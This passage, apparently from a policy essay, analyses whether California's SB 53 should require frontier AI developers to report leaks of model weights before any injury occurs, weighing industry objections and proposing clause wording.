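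A better argument against the July clause is the number of reports it would have required. Read literally, it covered an engineer who opened a weights file a day after her permission expired. A large company might have many such cases, and the state would have had to review every report. The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year for its work under the final bill. Many trivial reports would have added to that cost and could have hidden the serious ones.

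An injury requirement excludes nearly all the serious cases along with the trivial ones. A legislature could exclude the engineer more precisely by requiring that the weights reach someone outside the developer and its approved partners, or that they leave the places they are supposed to be kept. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks would both have met that requirement.

Opponents also wanted clearer rules about when to report. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers". BSA, a software industry group, called the bill's approach to catastrophic risk and dangerous capability unworkable. A death is easier to recognise than an increased risk of catastrophe, so vagueness is a reasonable objection to New York's risk test, but a weaker one to the July weights clause, which had no such test. Requiring an injury also creates uncertainty, because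 the developer has to decide whether the leak caused it.

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition also argued that developers can't be expected to report incidents in systems they don't control. This objection works against the harm condition, because a leaked model would hurt someone in such a system. A developer can check a leaked file against its own weights, but it has no comparable way to learn that a stranger used the file to injure somebody.

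In September the coalition also asked that developers have no obligations for models that unaffiliated parties had "substantially modified". Combined with the harm condition, this could have made many leaks permanently unreportable. Someone who wants to misuse a leaked model may well start by fine-tuning away its safeguards, and the developer could then argue that it was no longer responsible for the model that caused the injury.

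The coalition also pointed out that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. That is true of leaks, as the uncertainty about who leaked LLaMA shows. But the final version of SB 53 allows the developer to report what it knows and correct the report later.

The main argument against the harm condition is that it delays reporting until a leak has hurt someone. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models. In its June 2025 report, quoted in the committee's July analysis, the group noted that government monitoring in other fields collects reports of "near misses" as well as actual harm. Newsom had written in his veto message that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. Neither was discussing the weights clause, but a leak that has not yet hurt anyone is a clear example of a near miss.

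Early reports have limits too. A report within 72 hours would not have contained LLaMA, which was already spreading over BitTorrent. An early report might have helped more with Mistral's model, which stayed on the same Hugging Face page for over a year, although other users soon made their own versions.

The stronger reason for early reporting is that it gives people time to prepare. Suppose the leaked model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The committee's July analysis describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to find potential pandemic viruses, methods for making them, and DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. An agency that learned of the leak in March could ask those companies to screen more carefully seven months sooner than if it first heard in October, after someone had been hurt.

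The harm condition could also fail to trigger a report even after a leak has done harm. Someone who uses a leaked copy to plan an attack has no reason to reveal it, so the developer may never learn that the leak was involved.

The case against the harm condition is stronger than the case for it when a leak puts weights in strangers' hands. The developer usually finds out about the leak long before it could learn of any injury, and a short report takes little work. The condition is easier to defend for brief unauthorized access inside a company, where an agency may have nothing to do.

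### Wording that would cover partner leaks

The simplest change would be to delete the injury phrase from the weights clause in the state laws, which would restore SB 53's position of July 2025. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, supported the 17 July version in a letter on behalf of several organisations (Encode, 2025). Secure AI Project, another sponsor, described the July bill's reportable incidents as a "tightly defined set". Without the injury phrase, an outside theft like NovelAI's would be reportable if the model was large enough. Whether a partner leak was reportable would still depend on what "unauthorized" and "exfiltration" mean.

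Restoring New York's six terms without the risk test would solve most of that problem. "Misappropriation" would cover a researcher or employee who deliberately posted the weights, and "inadvertent release" would cover a partner's mistake. "Malicious use" would have to be defined or removed because, taken literally, malicious use of weights could include any harmful request a customer sends through an API, and most of those don't involve a leak.

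The incident definition could also borrow from the duty to secure unreleased weights, which has covered unauthorized transfers by internal and external parties since SB 53's July 2025 draft. A developer would then have to report any transfer it had not permitted, even one made by a partner with a right to hold the file. This part of the definition would not apply to models that anyone can legally download, because it would cover only unreleased weights.

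A clause built from these texts might cover "the theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release or unauthorized transfer of unreleased model weights, whether by an internal or external party". Under that wording, a developer large enough to be covered would have had to report both the LLaMA torrent and the Mistral leak. Meta could still have argued that LLaMA was already released, so the legislature would need to specify that weights shared only with approved recipients count as unreleased.

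The clause would also work better alongside the committee's abandoned amendment on danger thresholds. If developers had to report when a model first reached such a threshold, the agency would already know which models were the most dangerous when a leak report arrived. It could then decide quickly whether to warn anyone, and the developer would not have to prove an increased risk before reporting.
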